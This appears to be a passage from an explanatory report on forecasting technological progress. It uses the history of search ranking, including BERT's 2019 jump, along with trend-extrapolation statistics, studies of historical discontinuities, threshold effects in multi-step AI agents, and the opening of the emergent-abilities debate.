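These methods accumulated, unlike most of the changes in customer service software. BM25 scores became inputs to learned ranking, and BM25 often still selects the passages that a language model reorders. In 2019, a single search on such a system used a formula from 1994 and a neural network from 2018.

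### Written answers and search agents

All of these methods return a list of pages. In 2024, Google also began writing answers with AI Overviews, which are short generated summaries above the results. AI Search Decoded's *Google I/O 2026 Debrief* treats them as the start of a transformation that continued a year later with AI Mode. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the newer product uses a language model to split a question into many related searches, then write one response with links to supporting pages. The user can ask follow-up questions.

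A user could now type "My parcel from Japan has been at customs for nine days, what might I owe and whom do I call?" The model might search separately for import duties, usual delays and the courier's telephone number, so no single page has to contain the whole answer. The ranking programs still matter because the model can only draw on what the searches find, but a mistake in the model's writing can now spoil an answer even when the ranking was perfect.

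Google has also made its search software carry out tasks for users. According to PPC Land, AI Mode began telephoning local businesses in the US in July 2025 to ask about prices and availability, and Google expanded booking of restaurants, events and appointments across the country in November 2025. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced agents that monitor the web in the background, for instance for flats that meet a list of requirements. Paying subscribers were to get them first, that summer. In July, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience.

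How far written answers have replaced lists depends on whether one counts users or searches. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports Google's May 2026 figures of more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode. But Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that in October AI Mode accounted for only 6.8% of searches in data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Many people have evidently tried AI Mode but still do most of their searching elsewhere in Google. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's chief executive said that the total number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Query growth measures demand for search and doesn't show how much the answers have improved.

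### How researchers score a ranking

Researchers measure search quality with a test collection, which consists of documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Cyril Cleverdon pioneered the approach in the 1960s. Since the 1990s, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has produced many of the best-known collections. One of its queries, "Black Bear Attacks", comes with a note to the judges that a relevant document would discuss how often such attacks happen and what might cause them.

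The documents and judgements stay fixed, so a score from 2014 should mean the same as a score from 2004.

The right measure depends on what the user wants. If one good passage is enough, researchers often use mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@10. For each query, they find the highest-placed relevant passage in the first ten results and divide one by its position, or score the query zero if there is none. They then average these scores over all queries. If three queries have their first relevant passage in position 1, in position 4 and nowhere in the top ten, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. Moving a passage from second place to first adds 0.5 to that query's score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 0.01.

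For queries with many relevant documents, the usual measure is average precision. At the position of each relevant document, researchers compute the share of the documents up to that point that are relevant. They then average those shares, counting zero for any relevant document the program missed. If a query has two relevant documents and the program puts them in positions 1 and 4, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so average precision is 0.75.

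### A decade of improvements that didn't add up

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), a University of Melbourne study, examined whether published gains in ranking had produced any progress. It collected results on TREC collections from two leading conferences, covering 1998 to 2008 for one and 2004 to 2008 for the other. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that ranking had improved over the decade. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from the original TREC competition.

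*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, is a shorter account of the same survey, which covered 108 papers. On one typical collection, results from 2008 were no higher than those from 1998, and many of the new "improved" scores fell below the median of the original competitors. Terrier, a free search program available since 2005, scored 0.248 on that collection and beat all but four of the results published after its release. Later researchers also had the advantage over the original competitors of being able to study the queries and judgements first.

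Researchers can truthfully report many improvements without the field progressing if each starts from a weak baseline, meaning the older method used for comparison. If the best known system scores 0.33, one researcher might add synonyms to a plain word matcher and raise its score from 0.24 to 0.27. Another might add phrase matching to the original matcher and also get 0.27. Both can truthfully report a gain of 12.5%, but both programs still score far below the best system. A program with both additions would not necessarily score 0.30. If synonyms and phrase matching find mostly the same additional documents, it might score 0.28.

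Researchers have an incentive to leave the baseline weak, since tuning it shrinks the gain they can report. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, an opinion piece from December 2018, Lin suspected that weak baselines came from confirmation bias rather than bad faith. He cited a recent paper in which BM25 scored 0.238 and the best neural network scored 0.272. Lin tuned BM25 with query expansion on the same documents and got 0.299 without any neural network.

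That example might have been unusual, so Lin and others examined the literature on the collection he had used. Robust04, from TREC's 2004 competition, has 249 judged queries over a set of mostly news articles. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covers 109 papers from 2005 onwards with usable scores. Only six of them beat the best system in the 2004 competition, which had an average precision of 0.333. The highest score in the papers, 0.369, dated from 2009. In a third of the papers the baseline was below the median of the 2004 competitors, and in almost a quarter even the best result was below that median.

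Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could improve a strong baseline. They used each of five published networks to reorder the results of tuned BM25 with query expansion. Only one of the five made a significant difference, raising the score from 0.303 to 0.315 in one of the two set-ups. The test relied on one software package's versions of the networks, which learned only from the collection's own relevance judgements, without click data. Still, for ranking with little training data, the evidence consistently indicated that published research had made no clear progress for years and that neural networks had mostly failed to change that.

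### January 2019

Yang and colleagues did most of their survey in January 2019. On 7 January, Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho submitted a BERT-based program to the public leaderboard of another collection, MS MARCO. MS MARCO contains about a million real Bing queries and web page passages that people had marked as relevant. As described above, the program reordered a thousand candidates from BM25.

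*Passage Re-Ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) compares the result with earlier systems. The scores below are MRR@10 on the hidden test queries, multiplied by 100.

| System | Year of the method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, untuned | 1994 | 16.5 |
| KNRM, a neural network | 2017 | 19.8 |
| Conv-KNRM, its successor | 2018 | 27.1 |
| IRNet, the previous leader | on the leaderboard on 2 January 2019 | 28.1 |
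| BERT | 7 January 2019 | 35.8 |

The new score was 27% higher than the previous best, which had led the leaderboard five days earlier. If the first relevant passage had been at the same depth for every query, it would have moved from about position 3.6 to position 2.8. The gain was larger on a second collection, built from Wikipedia, where BERT scored 33.5 and the best earlier method 15.3, although Nogueira and Cho had pretrained this version on only half of Wikipedia to keep the test articles out of its training data.

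The weak-baseline objection doesn't refute this result, because the comparison was with the leader of a public competition and at least two other teams confirmed the gain within a few weeks. Lin retracted his doubts in print later that year. In a later survey, he, Nogueira and Yates wrote that a single model rarely produces a jump this large, whether in universities or companies.

The jump is harder to convert into years of progress. The best score rose by 11.6 points between BM25 and IRNet, over about 25 years. At that average rate, BERT's 7.7 points would have taken roughly 17 years, though the untuned BM25 score makes the rate look faster than it was. But Conv-KNRM had already gained 7.3 points on KNRM, which was only a year older, and at that rate BERT's gain would have taken about one year. Calling the jump a discontinuity therefore requires choosing a period for the earlier rate and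 defending that choice.

### Why the search record gave no warning

A careful forecaster at the end of 2018 would have excluded the gains over weak baselines, seen no improvement in the remaining results, and predicted that this would continue. Lin had done roughly that, and he was right about the evidence he had, but the BERT result came about a month after his article.

Past search scores could not have predicted this improvement, because it came from work outside search that did not affect those scores until someone applied it to search. BERT combined the transformer, a network design from 2017 that its inventors demonstrated on translation, with pretraining on general text, which several groups had developed for language tasks during 2018.

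Nogueira and Cho's experiments support this account. Their main program used less than 2% of the MS MARCO training examples, and three further days of training brought no improvement. Even with less than 0.3% of the examples, BERT beat IRNet by 1.4 points. Most of the information about language that the program needed must have come from pretraining, so a shortage of search data had not been the main obstacle. The large new collection still helped, because it gave researchers more examples to train on and a leaderboard to compete on.

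Someone who followed research on language tasks could still have partly predicted the jump. BERT had set records in question answering three months earlier. In his December article, Lin pointed out that neural networks had brought convincing gains in language tasks without any click data, and asked why search had seen nothing similar. He took the gap as a reason for doubt. It could equally have meant that search was behind and would catch up, though in 2018 nobody could have told from the scores which interpretation was right.

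### What the collections don't measure

There are serious reasons to think the flat scores understate how much search improved for users. Test collections of news articles contain hardly any spam, so a program scores no higher for removing it well. The documents never change, so a program gains nothing by finding new pages within minutes of publication. The collections also have no users, so programs have no clicks to learn from. Commercial search companies worked hard on removing spam, finding new pages quickly and learning from clicks, and searching the web may well have been much better in 2008 than in 1998.

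The Melbourne survey partly supports this view. Armstrong and colleagues found one task on which scores did keep improving, topic distillation, in which a program has to find good starting pages on the web for a broad subject. Links between pages matter much more for this task than for searching newspaper articles. Lin also accepted that companies with vast click records could get impressive results from neural networks, but he complained that nobody outside those companies could check the results.

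Search companies haven't published a fixed series of quality scores over twenty years, so the claim that commercial search improved steadily rests on user impressions, the companies' own accounts and the plausible mechanism of learning from clicks. Search probably did improve over the period, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether it did so at an even rate.

The companies' accounts of 2019 also describe uneven progress. The Express Tribune's *Google search gets smarter so queries don't have to* quotes Google's search vice president, who called BERT "the biggest leap forward in the past five years". Microsoft said that its large models had brought Bing's biggest quality improvements of the past year. Both companies were advertising, but they could have advertised steady progress instead.

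However, few users would have noticed a sudden improvement. Google at first used BERT for only one in ten searches in the US, all in English, with other countries and languages to follow. These were most likely longer questions, for which users were already used to odd results. The advance therefore reached the public gradually, although researchers had seen it arrive in a week.

Progress after the jump was again mostly incremental. By August 2021, when Lin and colleagues finished their survey, researchers had developed many variants of BERT, along with ways to handle longer documents and reduce the computation the method required. The survey describes the core technique as fairly mature, with models named after BERT still filling the leaderboard. In 2024, Google introduced written answers, which came, like BERT, from general work on language models. MRR@10 can't score these answers because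 they have no rank. A forecaster who knew only the two years after the jump might have expected further refinements in how programs order a list instead.

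## How a trend is extrapolated and how wrong it can be

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and continuing it into the future. It has worked fairly well for the costs of transistors, solar modules and dozens of chemicals. But a forecaster who extended the flat line of search scores at the end of 2018 would not have expected anything like the jump of the following January. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), a review of 25 studies, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues note that the method's success depends on choosing a suitable curve. It depends just as much on whether the causes of past improvement continue to operate.

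### From past prices to a forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the price of solar modules. They first chose a measure, the inflation-adjusted price per watt of capacity. Next they chose a scale. Solar prices have tended to fall by a similar percentage each year rather than by a similar number of dollars, and a straight line in dollars would eventually predict a negative price. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes become equal steps, so a steady percentage decline becomes a straight line:

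log y = a + bt

Here y is the price, t is the year, a sets the starting level and b is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of y. For solar modules, b was about −0.10, so the price fell roughly 10% a year. For a quantity that grows, b is positive and the doubling time is 0.69 / b years.

The forecaster then continues the line. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so 17 more years of decline at the same rate would bring the price to about $0.15 in 2030. Finally, the forecaster states how far off that estimate could be, so that readers don't take it as far more certain than it is. Farmer and Lafond's method gives about a two-in-three chance that the 2030 price falls between $0.05 and $0.42, and about a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much as in 2013.

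### Progress with time or with experience

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which Gordon Moore of Intel predicted would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time, as in the equation above. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

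log y = a − w log x

Cumulative production, x, counts every unit made so far. If w is 0.38, each doubling of x cuts the cost by about 23%. Under Moore's law the cost falls whether or not anyone buys the product, while under Wright's law a government could make solar power cheaper sooner by paying for more of it.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data. Besides Wright's law and Moore's law, the rules included one based on annual production and others that combined two causes. The researchers fitted each rule to a technology's data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by roughly 2.5% for each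 further year ahead.

A rule that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit accidents in the old data that won't recur. Among the remaining rules, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well because cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. If production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the logarithm of solar module costs fell by 0.121 a year while that of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.38, the same w they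 got by fitting Wright's law directly.

In their own test on 51 products, Wright's law again did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Wright's law therefore has no clear advantage for forecasting a cost in a given year, and such data can't easily show whether costs fall because of experience or because of something else that grows with time.

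### How the error grows

To calculate the error in advance, Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year's logarithm of cost equals last year's plus a typical change, μ, plus a random shock, n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The shocks have a standard deviation of K, and their effects last. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar modules this year, the model applies next year's change to the higher price. Fitting a line by ordinary regression implies instead that prices return to the line.

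The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then adds that average τ times to the latest value. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also off, because it averages only m noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster applies the same mistaken estimate at each of the τ steps, which multiplies that variance by τ². Together, in the simplest case:

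forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a measure of performance has doubled each year on average for seven years, with K = 0.5. The variance of a forecast three years ahead is 0.25 × (3 + 9/7), or about 1.07. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.04 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 2.8 either way. The central forecast is an eightfold gain, but the true gain has about a one-in-three chance of being less than 2.8-fold or more than 23-fold. The table extends the example to other horizons.

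| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the estimated drift | Standard deviation | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| 14 | 3.50 | 7.00 | 3.24 | 26 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, the error in the estimated rate is the larger of the two, so a forecaster with seven years of data can predict little about the next fourteen.

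A K of 0.5 is large by historical standards. Only DNA sequencing had a larger K in Farmer and Lafond's main test. But they also found that technologies which improve faster do so more erratically, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.55 for something that doubles every year. If AI follows the same pattern, its fast progress would be harder to forecast than slow progress in chemicals.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (m − 1) / (m − 3). This raises the three-year factor in the example from 2.8 to about 3.6.

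### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the simplest case.

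The likely reason is that shocks aren't independent: a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon. In the example above, this version of the formula gives a three-year factor of almost 5. They also found that forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes their main comparison allowed. If rates of progress often changed, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

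These results are good evidence that extrapolation can work, but they probably overstate somewhat how well it would work for a technology chosen in advance. Farmer and Lafond picked the improving technologies by looking at each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. They also tuned the strength of the correlation on the same forecasts they then compared with the model. The data came mostly from published studies of falling costs, so technologies that disappointed early may be missing. The data also cover only cost per unit, and scores on AI tests may not behave as regularly.

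### S-curves look like exponentials at first

Many things that grow exponentially later slow down because they approach a limit. The usual model is the logistic curve, a kind of S-curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the turning point, when growth starts to slow. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit, while another has the same start and early growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, and an ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After ten years they are at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970.

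*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data from an S-shaped curve show its growth rate but very little about its ceiling or turning point. The paper also describes curves whose growth starts to slow only at half the ceiling. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken before that point wouldn't show where the ceiling is.

Always fitting an S-curve instead tends to produce the opposite mistake. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits usually place the turning point close to the present, whether or not growth is about to slow. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since kept predicting an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. In July 2020, a study used an S-curve to forecast 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide by the end of the pandemic. By the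 time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been more than ten times that many cases.

Something similar may have happened with AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which AI systems succeed half the time, and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. They stressed that the data alone couldn't rule out continued exponential growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reported that METR's series was still rising exponentially at its last point in May 2026.

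*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes lookup tables that give the uncertainty about a curve's ceiling, based on how much of the curve the data cover and how noisy they are. But the tables apply only if growth is logistic, which early data can't establish. Sandberg and colleagues recommend looking for outside knowledge of the limit instead. In an epidemic, for instance, the number of people infected can't exceed the population.

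### Scores that stop at 100%

A straight-line extrapolation of benchmark scores soon exceeds the maximum of 100%. The best score on the telecom test of customer service agents rose from 49% to 97.8% in about nine months. Another nine months at the same rate would take it to 147%.

The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, are a better scale for such scores. The odds are about 0.96 at a score of 49% and about 44 at 97.8%, a 46-fold increase. If they rose 46-fold again, agents would fail about one task in 2,100. This forecast is at least possible, but it assumes that every task can be passed fairly. If one task in a hundred is broken, the score will stall near 99% however good the agents become.

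Changing the scale also can't restore information that the test no longer provides. Once almost every system passes, a few unlucky runs can change the odds more than a real improvement does. A bounded score therefore can't show whether the underlying ability is growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues note that METR designed the time horizon, which has no upper limit, for this reason.

### Changes of method

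A structural break is a lasting change in the level or rate of a series, usually because something new has started to drive it. The variance formula assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones. If the data contain no change of method, K reflects only the old method's ordinary fluctuations.

This can be misleading, as the search record shows. On Robust04, the collection of news articles that Yang and colleagues examined, the best published score stayed at 0.369 from 2009 to 2018. A forecaster who tracked the best score to date would have seen nine yearly changes of zero. The estimated drift and K would both have been zero, so the formula would have predicted no change and no error, however far ahead.

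A more careful forecaster might have allowed for some variation, say by setting K to 0.05, or about 5% a year. With nine past changes, the standard deviation one year ahead would then be about 0.053. In January 2019 BERT, a new method from outside the field, produced a 27% gain. That was on a different collection, but a gain of that size would be 4.6 standard deviations. Even with Farmer and Lafond's allowance for a poorly known K, its probability would be less than one in a thousand.

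Outside evidence about the limit didn't help either. In 2011, Trotman and Keeler asked in *Ad Hoc IR* why ranking had stopped improving in 1994. They used queries for which two or more people had independently judged the documents, and scored one person's choices against another's. The ranking formula BM25 often scored about as well as the second person, so they concluded there was very little room for improvement. This was a sensible way to look for a limit, but agreement between two people is not a hard limit, because a program could learn to predict the first person's judgements better than a second person does.

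*MS MARCO* (2021), a paper on that collection, shows that scores on the leaderboard where BERT made its gain kept rising afterwards. Anyone forecasting search after the break therefore needed a new rate as well as a new starting point, but had very little data for estimating that rate. For space launch, *From Sputnik to Starship* fits Wright's law to costs and finds signs that they have fallen faster with experience since about 2010. Its central scenario uses the growth in payload since then as a guide and projects a fall from $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040. This projection is possible only because there are now fifteen years of data since the apparent break.

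Farmer and Lafond's forecasts did reasonably well across their whole dataset, even though it includes several clear breaks in trend. Ge and colleagues offer one explanation of how a trend can continue despite breaks. In their model, overall capability is the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve. If a new technology takes off whenever an older one levels off, overall capability can look exponential for a long time, but it flattens once new technologies stop arriving. If breaks are modest and frequent, past data include them, so K gives some idea of their size. The method is most likely to fail when breaks are rare and large, because a short record may contain none.

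Sarma and colleagues recommend developing monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. For search in 2018, that would have meant following language-model research as well as search scores.

### Do customer service and search meet the conditions?

Extrapolating a trend requires that whatever produced past improvement keeps working in much the same way, and that the measure of progress stays meaningful. Nagy and colleagues tried to meet the second condition by including only technologies whose unit kept the same function, though even this is hard in practice. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets have improved greatly over the years, so the price of a set understates the progress. Even a consistent unit can mislead. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5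 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Customer service meets neither condition. Researchers have repeatedly replaced their tests, and companies define a resolved request in different ways. The longest series from a single test covers less than two and a half years, which gives only two full yearly changes. With three changes or fewer, the expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's method is infinite, so the method can't produce a usable error estimate. A forecaster could use quarterly changes instead, but the scores would still come from a single period in which language models drove the progress.

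The sources of progress changed even more than the tests did. Improvements first came from better menus, then from labelled calls and lists of intents, and now come largely from models that other companies train for general use. The trend in those general models is better evidence about future customer service agents than the history of customer service software is about AI. Forecasting gradual AI progress from that history relies on the weaker of these two inferences.

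Search comes closer to supporting a reliable extrapolation. Its fixed test collections kept the same documents and relevance judgements for years, long enough to estimate both a rate of progress and a margin of error. The measure was sound for the task it covered, but the sources of progress changed, because the most important advance came from research on language rather than from further work on ranking formulas.

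Commercial search may have had a steadier source of improvement in its users' clicks, which accumulate with each search much as a manufacturer's experience accumulates with each aeroplane. If so, quality might rise predictably with the number of searches served, but outsiders can't check this without a long series of the companies' own quality scores. Ranking scores also don't apply to written answers, so the old collections cover less and less of what people use search for.

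## How often technologies jump, and how thresholds cause jumps

A short record may contain no large jumps even if they do happen, so a forecaster who wants to know how common they are has to look at other technologies. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected cases to serve as a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable.

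*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported results for 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, though the project's own statistics count 38. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once, in trends clear enough to make the jump unmistakable. Another five each brought between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead, but Grace didn't find them remarkable because the trends were so noisy, short or patchy.

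### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured a jump by estimating the rate of past progress, calculating how long that rate would have taken to reach the new record, and subtracting the time that had actually passed. In its example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend.

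These are the ten largest clear cases, with AI Impacts' estimates of their size.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
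| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest working temperature | 140 |

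The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice as effective as TNT by weight. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. On a straight line, adding 1.5 every thousand years, the bomb came three million years early. On an exponential curve, multiplying by four every thousand years, it came about 5,600 years early, which is fairly close to the estimate AI Impacts made from fuller data. The bomb is a huge jump on any reasonable curve, but it is less certain that the Great Eastern was a large one. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that accelerating curve is extended instead, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

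Whether a technology jumps also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was a jump of two thousand years of progress for short messages but possibly no progress for long ones.

### Why a third of trends is not a base rate

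Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, clear jump. The researchers mostly chose trends in which they or somebody else suspected a jump, and they paid people for suggestions, so the figure should not be read as AI's chance of one. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, though it examined some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

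Even with a fair sample, a forecaster would need to decide how to measure the rate of jumps. The trends averaged about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which gives a 1% chance over a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If an AI benchmark gets ten new records a year, it gets a hundred data points in a decade, and at 1.4% each, the chance of at least one jump is 76%. I would not use either number for AI, because the old trends often went decades or centuries between records. Estimating a rate from the history first requires an argument that the chance of a jump grows with time, the number of attempts, or something else.

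Measuring jumps in years also makes large ones nearly impossible in a fast-moving field. A quantity that doubles every year would have to grow about a thousandfold at once to get ten years ahead, and by a factor of about 10³⁰ to get a century ahead. AI Impacts looked at two AI trends and found no jump of more than ten years in either. The ratings of chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years above the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, a neural network famous for its success at labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead, and there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The jump in search scores in January 2019, of between one and 17 years, is small compared with a century. So the absence of century-long jumps in AI is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in any sense that matters for planning.

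The investigation is more useful as evidence about where jumps occur. Trends in one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting unclear ones, against 0.7 for other trends. A feature can jump because somebody decides to pay for it. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and wore out its barrels, but these flaws mattered less because it was meant to frighten Parisians.

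General AI capability seems less like these cases, since many companies compete to improve it and would already have made an easy fivefold gain. A single benchmark could be more like ship size if few developers had tried to do well on it. Part of the contrast may be a selection effect, because people who suggest possible jumps are more likely to notice jumps in products.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and the record temperature for superconductivity then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace counted the trends quickly and recommends checking the count before relying on it. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise both the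 starting point of the forecast and the expected rate of progress.

### A new kind of energy and an ocean 1,600 miles wide

Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power because they used a different physical process. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while a fission bomb splits atomic nuclei, which releases vastly more energy for the same weight. Data on chemical explosives could not have shown how large that gain would be. A physicist who knew about fission in 1939 could have made a rough estimate from measurements of nuclei.

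The first non-stop transatlantic flight caused just as abrupt a jump in the records but had a more ordinary cause. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, and Alcock and Brown averaged about 122, a gain of 9% a year. But none of that speed counted towards the record for crossing the ocean until an aeroplane could fly the 1,600 or so miles across it, so sixteen years of gains entered the record at once.

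Grace estimates that an aeroplane able to cross the Atlantic at the Wright brothers' speed in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The jump was so large because aeroplanes could not make the crossing until later, and by then their speed had increased much more than that of ships.

This is a threshold effect, a sudden change in a result that occurs when a smoothly changing quantity passes a critical level. The intercontinental missile is an even clearer example. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to cover the distance. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, that means about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. The first missile that could cross was therefore certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, whereas the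 record of crossings contained no rockets until one succeeded.

The two causes can combine. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which is a threshold, and the United States spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) to get past it. Still, the two causes call for different kinds of forecasting. A forecaster could have anticipated the flight from the right two trends and the width of the ocean, but anticipating the bomb required knowing about a scientific discovery that was only a few years old.

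### Twenty steps in a row

Software has thresholds too. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to handle an insurance claim, such as finding the policy, reading the receipts and working out the payment, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰. This is the same formula as pass^k for equally hard tasks, except that the exponent here counts steps instead of repeated attempts. The table shows the chance of finishing tasks of different lengths.

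| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% | 24% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 38% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% | 57% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 71% |

Between the second row and the last, success per step rises by only nine percentage points, but the share of claims the agent finishes rises from about one in eight to four in five. Halving a small error rate per step raises the chance of finishing a claim to about its square root. For example, the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, close to the 36% in the table.

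This makes the improvement steep but not necessarily sudden. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% means cutting errors to a tenth. If developers halve the error rate every year, that takes a little over three years, and the 20-step score passes through every value in between. Alcock and Brown's jump took a day because a flight that ends halfway doesn't set a record. Scores on a 20-step task would show a similar jump only if errors per step fell very quickly, or if nobody tested the agent for a few years.

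The last column suggests why progress on a broad test can look smoother than progress on any task in it. Performance improves early on the five-step tasks and late on the hundred-step tasks, so the average rises at a fairly even pace. A company that needs only the 20-step task would get a poor forecast from the average.

Real agents' mistakes aren't independent, and agents can sometimes fix them. Even a modest ability to do so can greatly increase success on long tasks. If an agent with 90% success per step learns to notice and fix half of its errors, its effective success per step rises to 95%, and its success on the whole claim triples from 12% to 36%, although it is no better at doing any step the first time.

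### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about jumps of this kind since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argues that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

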